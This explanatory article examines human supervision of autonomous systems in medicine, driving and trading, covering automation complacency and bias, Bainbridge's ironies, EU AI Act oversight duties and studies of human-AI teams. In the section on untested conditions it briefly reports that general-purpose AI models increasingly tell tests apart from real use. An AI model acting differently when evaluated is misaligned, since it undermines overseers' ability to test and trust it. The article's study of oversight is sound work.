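# Human supervision of autonomous AI in high-harm domains, and complacency with systems that are almost always right

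## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task by itself unless someone intervenes. Examples include cars that steer themselves, software that drafts cancer treatments and algorithms that trade shares. Because their mistakes can kill people or cost fortunes, the organisations that run these systems usually assign a supervisor to watch the system, judge its output and step in when it fails. Most of the basic ideas about this role come from psychologists and engineers who studied it in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits for decades before modern AI existed.

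A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A medical physicist at a cancer clinic reviews radiotherapy plans drawn up by software, which set where the beams enter the body and how much radiation each region receives. The physicist has approved 2,000 plans, all of them correct. For the next one, the software has used a scan from before the patient's last operation, so the beams cross a loop of bowel that has since moved into their path. The physicist has five minutes to review this plan, which looks like all the others, meets every dose limit on the summary page and carries no warning.

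### The steps of supervision

Supervision is a loop of watching and acting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then checks the effect. Where failures are rare, it helps to divide the loop into smaller steps. Assessing a risk involves noticing a problem and then diagnosing it, and a person can spot an odd reading but misjudge its cause. After the intervention, someone still has to recover the situation and complete the original task.

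To monitor plan 2,001, the physicist needs time to open it and access to the records behind it. If the date of the scan is in another computer system, or arrives after treatment has begun, diligence will not help. Even if the date is on the screen, the physicist may miss it because it is in small type on the third tab. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether a cue is available and whether it is detected, and they blame failures of detection on poor displays and too little viewing time as well as on lapses of attention. Once the physicist notices an old date, diagnosis requires knowledge of the field, because the date could be a clerical slip or the sign of a dangerous plan.

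A supervisor needs some standard for when to stop a treatment, since a needless delay also harms patients. The supervisor also needs the authority to intervene, which may exist only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups with different levels of support, and advisers had the formal power to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for EU institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the advisers had too many cases and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

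Recovery is easy to forget because in many jobs it looks like a formality. The physicist can perhaps run the software again on the right scan, but a driver who takes over from a car at speed has to steer it immediately. The moment when a person resumes control from the system is called the takeover. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) uses a laboratory task that shows how much a person may have to do after an alarm. Participants supervise the life support of a simulated space capsule. When the alarm lights up, they have to find out which of nine malfunctions has occurred, usually by calling up two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. They then order a repair, which takes a minute, and control the affected subsystem by hand in the meantime. If they ordered the wrong repair, the light stays red and they continue manual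 control until they find the right one.

A supervisor can have time, information, skill and authority and still supervise badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions that an effective supervisor must meet: causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two cover cases that a job description tends to miss, such as a supervisor who is too ill to act on what the screen shows, or one who knows how to check a plan but doesn't make the effort.

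### Approving, watching and auditing

The main difference between supervisors, according to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), is whether the system would act if they did nothing. No patient receives treatment without the physicist's signature, so engineers would call the physicist "in the loop". The driver of a self-driving car is "on the loop", because the car keeps going by default and the driver can stop or redirect it. Two designs can look nearly alike and still differ in this way. One computer acts only if the supervisor approves, while another acts unless the supervisor objects within a set time. If the supervisor falls asleep, the first does nothing and the second goes ahead.

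An auditor reads the records a day or a month later, too late to save the individual case, and can only change how the system behaves from then on. A delayed review is not an audit if the system's plans wait for it. If a clinic holds all plans until a weekly meeting has reviewed them, the meeting can still stop a bad one. People can also control a system beforehand by setting limits on what it may do. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could object. The driver can at most adjust the sensitivity of the braking in advance.

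Having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest form of supervision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it also turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Having a person watch the system with the power to veto its actions preserves speed but relies on that person's vigilance. Reviewing aggregate results works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The same work recommends combining these forms according to the stakes, with individual approval only for decisions above a certain value or those affecting vulnerable people.

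An order at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 showed that a gate may provide little protection. The order set off 711 alerts. According to a final notice from the Bank of England, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The pop-up window showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without reading the others. A further layer of supervision also failed. Fortune (2024) reported that many staff were away for a bank holiday and that the team responsible for flagging trading errors noticed too late.

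Human approval is harder still to rely on with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it impossible to approve each action of an agent on a long task. That seems too strong for agents that pause often, but approving each action does become less practical as tasks get longer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that people are most useful at decision boundaries and when something anomalous occurs. It also offers a simple test of whether a check is real, which is whether the agent asks before it does anything irreversible. A person asked afterward has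 only been notified and has no control over the action.

### The four stages that a system can take over

A supervisor's job depends on which parts of the task the system performs. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), proposed dividing tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This division is still the usual one. In a self-driving car, for example, cameras pick up a shape, software classifies it as a pedestrian, a planner selects braking, and the brakes engage. Designers can automate any of the stages, wholly or in part. A hospital tool that marks suspicious regions on a scan stops at analysis and leaves the treatment to the doctor.

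A wrong output tends to do more harm when the system automates a later stage of the work, such as choosing a response, than an earlier one, such as diagnosing the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots in simulated icing conditions one of two aids. One showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also showed a recommended response. Pilots with either aid responded correctly more often than unaided pilots when the aid was right, but did worse than them when it was wrong. Wrong output hurt performance more when the aid included recommendations.

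Automating the last stage can make it harder for people to take over when the automation fails. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Their performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, they recovered less well if they had been taken out of that stage. Manzey and colleagues found similar results with 56 engineering students in the space capsule task. All three of their aids improved performance, but participants had difficulty returning to manual control after using the aid that carried out the whole repair once they had confirmed it. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, however, people whose system acted by itself unless they vetoed it coped better with a breakdown, apparently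 because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that this result is hard to interpret because time pressure differed between the groups and practice had strong effects.

### Complacency, bias and trust

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual risk of failure warrants. A supervisor who seldom checks a system is therefore not complacent if the system rarely fails and its failures do little harm. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers developed the first concept for people who monitor a running process and the second for people who receive advice, but the two overlap when someone accepts an output without looking further.

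The resulting mistakes are either omission errors or commission errors. In an omission error, the supervisor misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The physicist makes one if she approves plan 2,001 because the summary page shows no warning. The Citigroup trader did not, since the alerts fired. In a commission error, the supervisor follows the system's advice although it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues point out that this can happen because people don't look at the contrary evidence, look and discount it, or look without taking it in. The difference matters because a rule that makes supervisors open the record helps only those who would not have looked.

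Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. A tool that is right 99 times in 100 overall may do poorly with patients unlike those in its training data, and a well-calibrated supervisor trusts it less with those patients. Too little trust also does harm, because a supervisor may replace a correct output with a wrong one. This is called a false override. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce errors and biases. The examples below are invented.

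| Term | Driving | Medicine | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | A driver glances up once a minute while the car steers through roadworks. | A physicist opens the dose map for one plan in fifty, although the software is new to the clinic. | A risk officer stops comparing an algorithm's positions with its limits after a quiet year. |
| Automation bias | A driver takes the car's speed display as the legal limit and stops reading road signs. | A radiologist reads the software's score and looks at the scan only to confirm it. | A trader takes a model's price for a bond and ignores the latest deals. |
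| Omission error | The car gives no warning of a stalled lorry, and the driver does not brake. | The software marks no bleeding on a head scan, and the doctor overlooks a small one. | No alert fires on an order with an extra zero, and the desk lets it run. |
| Commission error | The car suggests a lane change into a closed lane, and the driver confirms it. | A doctor prescribes the recommended drug despite an allergy in the patient's notes. | A trader sells on a signal that rests on an outdated price, with the correct price on the next screen. |
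| Calibrated trust | A driver leaves the steering to the car on a dry motorway and takes the wheel when snow covers the markings. | A doctor relies on a tool for adult fractures and reads children's scans unaided, because the tool learned from adults. | A trader lets the algorithm handle ordinary orders and pauses it around a central bank announcement. |

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits, is the classic account of why supervision is hard. Bainbridge argues that a designer who sees human operators as unreliable and inefficient will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. No one chose these tasks to suit human strengths, and they often include handling the abnormal conditions in which the plant is hardest to control. The operator also has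 a new duty to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

To take over from an automated system, operators need skills they no longer practice because the system does the work. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, and it grows only through use and feedback. Researchers now call this loss deskilling. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than ordinary operation does.

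The person taking over also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act within seconds has no time to do this and decides on minimal information.

People are bad at monitoring. Citing wartime-era research on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without paying attention to them. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard requires designers to give users an active role at every level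 of automation, on the grounds that passive users lose track of the system's state.

Even a perfectly attentive operator might not be able to supervise the system. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, using more variables and working faster. The operator cannot follow its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the job itself, it is unclear how far it can be trusted to check the results, and Bainbridge calls the monitoring task "impossible". This step is the most open to objection, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, and a supervisor may know things that the system does not. The physicist could not compute the dose for plan 2,001 by hand, but anyone who knows about the operation can see that the scan is too old. The argument is strongest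 in fast control tasks, where person and machine work from the same data and the machine is better at using them.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents. They point to experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct once it has passed its tests. They say the evidence on agents is still emerging, and some of it is self-reported by users. Bainbridge expected human supervisors to remain. She wrote that automating some tasks costs more than the product is worth and that the public will not accept high-risk systems without a human component.

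## Why keep a human supervisor over a system that is usually right?

The public attitude that Bainbridge described helps explain why supervisors are kept, but it does not show that they do any good. Other reasons for keeping them are more substantial. Some errors cause permanent harm, and some arise in conditions that nobody tested. A single fault can recur across a whole fleet of cars or chain of hospitals. A person on site may know something the system does not, and someone has to be accountable for the outcome. These reasons require different kinds of supervisor, and some do not require a person to watch each case.

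### What a high average leaves out

The obvious argument against a human supervisor is that it seems odd to let people correct software that is right more often than they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People scored 91% on the original version of each question, even though the researchers had already dropped those that fewer than three people in four could answer.

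The models did less well when they had to be right every time. The questions came in families of four close variants, with changes such as different names or reordered clauses. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. For the same five models, the average was 86% of families.

Some drop is inevitable, because sixteen answers offer more chances to fail than one, but this one was surprisingly small. If a model is right 97.8% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, had that single-try score but got all sixteen answers right 92.4% of the time. Its errors must therefore cluster on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Four tries instead of one raised its score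 only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

Two systems with the same average accuracy can therefore need different checks. If errors are random, an operator can catch many of them by running the system twice and comparing the answers, but this won't catch an error the system makes every time. If a patient's anatomy triggers such an error, the software will be wrong about that patient on every run, even if its record with other patients is excellent.

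An average also counts all errors alike, so a radiotherapy plan that wastes a little machine time counts the same as one that burns the bowel. The benchmark is also a limited guide to clinics or roads, because the researchers selected questions that at least one model had failed and gave the models no search or coding tools. They did not ask people the same question repeatedly, so the results do not show that people are more consistent than the models.

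### Testing the reasons for supervision

A clinic cannot take back a dose of radiation. Having a person check just before an irreversible step like this can be worth a long delay, depending on the errors the supervisor catches and the new ones they introduce. This doesn't require anyone to watch everything that leads up to the step. But delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a physicist holds back a sound plan for treating a fast-growing tumour. Where engineers can define the danger exactly, such as a dose above a fixed limit, a hard block in the software is likely to be more reliable than a person.

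Untested conditions are harder to guard against, because a test score covers only the cases in the test. The EDPS cites a Tesla on Autopilot that in 2016 failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky. A system may also have no mechanism for handing over control, even when it registers high uncertainty. The EDPS therefore lists the common belief that a system will hand over when it cannot cope among the false assumptions about oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose AI models more often distinguish between tests and real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

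A supervisor with broad knowledge may recognise a situation that the system's developers never thought of. But the situation may also be new to the supervisor, and there may be no alarm to draw attention to it. This reason for keeping a supervisor is strongest when a system is new. It weakens as a record of real use builds up, and becomes stronger again when engineers change the software or managers move it to a new city or hospital.

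A fault in planning software is present in every clinic that runs the same version, whereas a tired physicist makes mistakes in only one. The Boeing 737 MAX had a fault of this kind. Its automatic system for adjusting the stabiliser sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and according to the EDPS, pilots with inadequate training hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Each crew had very little time and information only from its own aircraft. Regulators grounded the model after the second crash, when the pattern had become visible.

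The risk of a repeated fault is therefore mainly a reason to have a supervisor who sees many cases and can stop every copy of the system. Local supervisors help if they report what they find, but a physicist who corrects one odd plan without reporting it leaves the fault in place everywhere else. A trader watching one firm's algorithm cannot tell that twenty other firms are selling on the same signal.

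A second system from another company may be less independent of the first than it looks. Kelly and colleagues describe a family of spatial puzzles in which 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three variants together accounted for 11. Human supervisors can also miss the same errors as each other if they all had the same training and look at the same summary screen.

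The best reason to have a person on each case is that the person has evidence the system lacks. The physicist can stop plan 2,001 if she knows about the operation, and a driver can follow the hand signals of a police officer the car has not recognised. It also helps if people and machines make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues compared the two across 19 kinds of question and found a correlation of −0.64, so people tended to do well where models did badly. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and good at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak.

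This advantage disappears if the supervisor has only the information the system has and is no better at interpreting it. It can also disappear because the system has improved. Once engineers link the planning software to the surgical records, an automatic check can reject all scans that predate an operation, and the clinic no longer depends on the physicist to catch them.

When a treatment goes wrong, the patient needs someone who can explain the decision, repair what can still be repaired, and face the consequences of any negligence. Software cannot do this, but the person who does it need not have been supervising the system at the time. The hospital's managers chose the system and decided how long each review should take, so they can often answer for more of what happened than the physicist who did the review.

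### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk.

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Providers must also enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a supervisor can know about the bias and still approve a plan without opening the record. For remote biometric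 identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

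Article 4 is broader and covers the staff of any organisation that provides or deploys AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. It originally required these organisations to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Lawmakers weakened it in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Organisations must now take measures that support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Article 26 therefore imposes the firmer duty to use trained supervisors.

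The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
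| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system for effective oversight and enable awareness of automation bias | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent, trained supervisors with authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |

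As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. When they do, they will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that installs planning software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 26.

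The Act applies less directly to transport. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a sudden wrong turn of the wheel could cause a collision. For cars and aircraft, however, officials only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write detailed rules under those industries' separate laws.

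The duties also remain vague in practice. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects that nobody says exactly who the supervisor is or how to enforce the requirement. Article 26 describes the qualities a supervisor needs, but it doesn't specify how many cases the supervisor should review per hour or the minimum share of errors they must catch.

### The case against supervisors

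The broadest evidence against adding a person comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

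The result depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the same set-up used pictures of birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are weaker at a task are also weaker at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel-review result is more worrying for supervision of a system that is nearly always right, because there the AI was better than the people.

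The problem persists with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, human-AI combinations performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the direction of the result, which matches the earlier analysis, is more certain than its exact size.

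These findings are strong evidence against having a weaker judge reconsider every answer from a stronger system. They apply less to a supervisor who leaves most outputs alone and looks for a few specific dangers, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The experiments also measured overall performance, such as accuracy or quality, so a team could score lower on average and still prevent the worst accidents. That still needs to be tested, since a supervisor who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones in ordinary cases may do no better in dangerous ones.

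Some evidence supports dividing the work instead. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis planned such a division, and their average gain was not statistically significant. Dividing the work does suit the radiotherapy case, where the physicist can check the scan and leave the beam angles to the software.

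Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the protection that oversight policies expect of them. The policies then do harm by creating a false sense of security and making vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage the algorithms cause. If a hospital buys software only because a physicist will check its plans, and the checks are ineffective, relying on the physicist has made patients less safe.

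One example of oversight without power is the algorithm that Britain's exam regulator used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Green's objection is convincing against rules that assume oversight will work, but it does not rule out a supervisor whose effect has been measured. Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Organisations now usually appoint a supervisor first and find out after an accident whether the arrangement worked.

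After such an accident, the supervisor can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If the physicist signs plan 2,001 after her five minutes, the form will have her name on it, but not the names of the manager who set the time limit or the engineer who left the scan date off the summary page.

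Defenders of supervision can reply that blame should fall on whoever had control. Investigators can ask whether a competent person, with the time and information the supervisor had, could realistically have prevented the harm. If not, they should examine the role of whoever set those conditions. The duties in Article 26 to provide authority and support are consistent with this view, but they do not settle who is liable after an accident. Elish's criticism is therefore a serious objection to using a supervisor mainly as someone to hold responsible.

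### Conditions for keeping a supervisor

A supervisor over a system that is usually right is worth keeping if all of the following hold:

- The system's failures can do serious harm, and an automatic check would not prevent them equally well.
- The supervisor has evidence that the system lacks, or is good at spotting the kinds of mistake it makes.
- The supervisor has the time and authority to act before the harm becomes permanent.
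- Tests or operating records show that the supervisor prevents more harm than false overrides and delays cause.

An organisation can name a manager to answer for the outcome without asking anyone to watch a screen, so accountability is not on the list. The physicist meets the first condition, and the second if she can see the surgical record. Five minutes may be too short for her to meet the third, and the clinic would have to measure the fourth to know whether she meets it. If a supervisor fails one of these conditions, the organisation can redesign the job or move the person to a post that monitors many sites at once. Letting the system run alone is safe only if its failures are tolerable without a supervisor. If they are not, and no workable form of supervision would catch them, the organisation should restrict what the system does or not use it for that task.

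## Why do people stop checking a system that rarely fails?

A supervisor who has the time, authority and evidence to catch a system's errors may still stop looking for them. Psychologists have proposed several causes more specific than laziness. Other tasks compete for the supervisor's attention, and trust builds up while nothing goes wrong. Rare signals become harder to notice the longer someone watches for them, and the mind wanders. The supervisor may also accept the system's answer instead of forming their own, or feel that someone else shares the responsibility. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

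### Competing tasks

In 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the first experimental evidence of automation complacency. Their participants, who were not pilots, worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They manually kept a drifting marker on its target and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

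For half of the participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions caught. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was about 72% in both halves. Participants caught 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability was constant, but 82% when it varied. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that people detected over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges by hand.

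In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the failures well whether or not reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and participants in the first experiment probably missed them because they were attending to their manual tasks. The exact rates are weak evidence about modern systems, since even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight.

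Studies of eye movements support this explanation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which people who missed failures had looked less often at the automated part of the display. But two attempts to solve the problem by moving that part to the centre of the screen failed, so people can apparently have a gauge in front of them without paying attention to it.

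Pilots' reports also point to distraction. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, discusses an analysis of 143 incidents that aviation staff reported between 1986 and 1992. The most common problem was a failure to monitor, most often because of another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent reason. Gawron's example is an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972. The crew were concentrating on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

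### Trust after a run of successes

Each correct output gives a supervisor some reason to trust the system and put less effort into checking it. When a skipped check does no harm, the supervisor is rewarded for the reduced effort and finds the next check easier to skip. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. A failure has the opposite effect, which they expected to be stronger.

They tested this with AutoCAMS, their simulated space capsule. Eighty-eight engineering students worked with an aid that diagnosed each fault and repaired it once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Before confirming, students could open the raw readings to check the diagnosis. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. The students had all practised finding faults by hand, and the experimenters had warned them that the aid was reliable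 but not perfect. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones in a row. Half of the students had also seen it fail once at the start.

Trust changed roughly as expected. In the long sessions, participants who had seen no failure trusted the aid more after each of the first three half-hour blocks. Those who had seen an early failure trusted it much less, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that failure.

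In the long sessions, participants who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and neither group's rate changed significantly over time. When the aid failed at the end, 9 of the 44 participants who had seen no earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one. The number of correct diagnoses before the failure made no significant difference. Among participants who had not seen the aid fail before, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20.

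The experiment is therefore good evidence that a failure makes people more careful, but much weaker evidence that each success makes them less careful. Two hours may be too short to show a gradual decline. Manzey and colleagues note that in real jobs these effects develop over months or years.

The results also suggest that trust is a poor guide to behaviour, because trust recovered after the early failure while the extra checking continued. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is what people do. The two are positively correlated, but often weakly. In an experiment that Gawron describes, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. A hospital can't find out how often its physicists open the scans by surveying their trust in the planning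 software.

### Long watches and wandering thoughts

The wartime-era research that Bainbridge cited was about the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by asking people to monitor a pointer moving around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. His task involved no automated system, so the effect does not depend on trust in a machine. Apart from time on watch, people also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

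Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines. Monitoring may use up mental resources because it is hard and stressful, or it may be so monotonous that people start thinking about other things. Gouraud and colleagues favour a larger role for mind wandering, which took up between 24% and 60% of people's time in the studies they reviewed. In one of these studies, pilots flew an approach to landing in a simulator and answered occasional questions about their thoughts. They had more unrelated thoughts when the automation was doing more of the work and they didn't need to interact with it. Designers had hoped that pilots would use this time to plan the rest of the flight.

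Mind wandering may also reinforce itself. People whose thoughts have drifted take in less of what is on the display, so their understanding of the situation becomes outdated. The display then means less to them and is less likely to hold their attention. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency frees up attention, which then drifts to unrelated thoughts, but they say mind wandering could also lead to complacency. Nobody has yet established which comes first.

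People did better in Parasuraman's experiment with only the gauges than this research would suggest, probably partly because failures every few minutes kept them alert. A physicist who has never seen the software make a mistake has no such reminders, and may be inattentive even when she has nothing else to do.

### The system's answer and shared responsibility

A supervisor who is paying attention can still go wrong because she sees the system's answer before forming her own. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) separated this effect from simple dependence on help. Participants in a simulated process-control task used a decision aid that was right several times in a row. The aid then disappeared without warning for one group and gave wrong advice to another. A control group never had the aid.

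Losing the aid made participants slower and slightly less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. Those who lost the aid could still do much of the work, so a loss of skill or readiness cannot explain most of the errors among those given wrong advice. The advice itself must have caused most of these errors, either because participants accepted it instead of looking for evidence or because it changed how they interpreted the evidence.

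Shared responsibility could also lead people to check less. People often put in less effort when a group is responsible for the result, and a supervisor may treat the software as another member of the group. The physicist might assume that its developers have tested for outdated scans, or that the radiographer will check the date before treatment. This explanation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the other causes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second supervisor does not reliably remove the problem. That finding does not show that sharing responsibility causes it.

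### Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model

Parasuraman and Manzey combined these causes in a single model. How closely someone checks a system depends on the person (such as their attitude to automation), the situation (such as the number of other tasks) and the system (such as how reliable and consistent it has been). Together, these factors can draw attention away from checking, so the supervisor gathers less information or processes it less carefully. Usually the system is right and nothing happens, which makes the supervisor even less inclined to check. When the system is wrong, the supervisor may make an omission or commission error. If she notices the failure, she becomes more careful again.

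Researchers had treated automation bias mainly as a mistake in weighing evidence. In this model, much of it occurs earlier, because the supervisor never gives the contrary evidence full attention. If that is correct, most people who accept wrong advice would be unaware of the evidence against it.

The review also found that novices and experts are both susceptible, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. An expert may know what a bad plan looks like, but her attention is as limited as anyone else's, and she has probably seen more correct plans than a novice has. The conclusion about training may be too pessimistic, since people in AutoCAMS who had seen the aid fail made fewer errors, and later training experiments have built on that finding.

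Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron reviews an experiment with 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring an automated system. They were also worse at a manual tracking task, and questionnaire scores correlated strongly with boredom and everyday lapses of attention. The questionnaire may therefore have measured general inattentiveness as much as anything specific to automation.

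Merritt and colleagues developed a newer questionnaire and tested it on 475 people online. Attitudes to monitoring predicted how often people said they would check a system in imaginary situations (the monitoring score had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency). The older questionnaire did not predict this. Nobody in the study supervised a real system, so the result does not justify using such questionnaires to select supervisors.

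### Three routes to a commission error

Manzey and colleagues' AutoCAMS experiment, which compared three types of aid, also showed that a wrong answer can strongly affect trained people. Of the 56 students, 42 had an aid. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid misdiagnosed a fault, and 18 of the 42 students accepted its answer. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The three types of aid produced similar numbers of errors.

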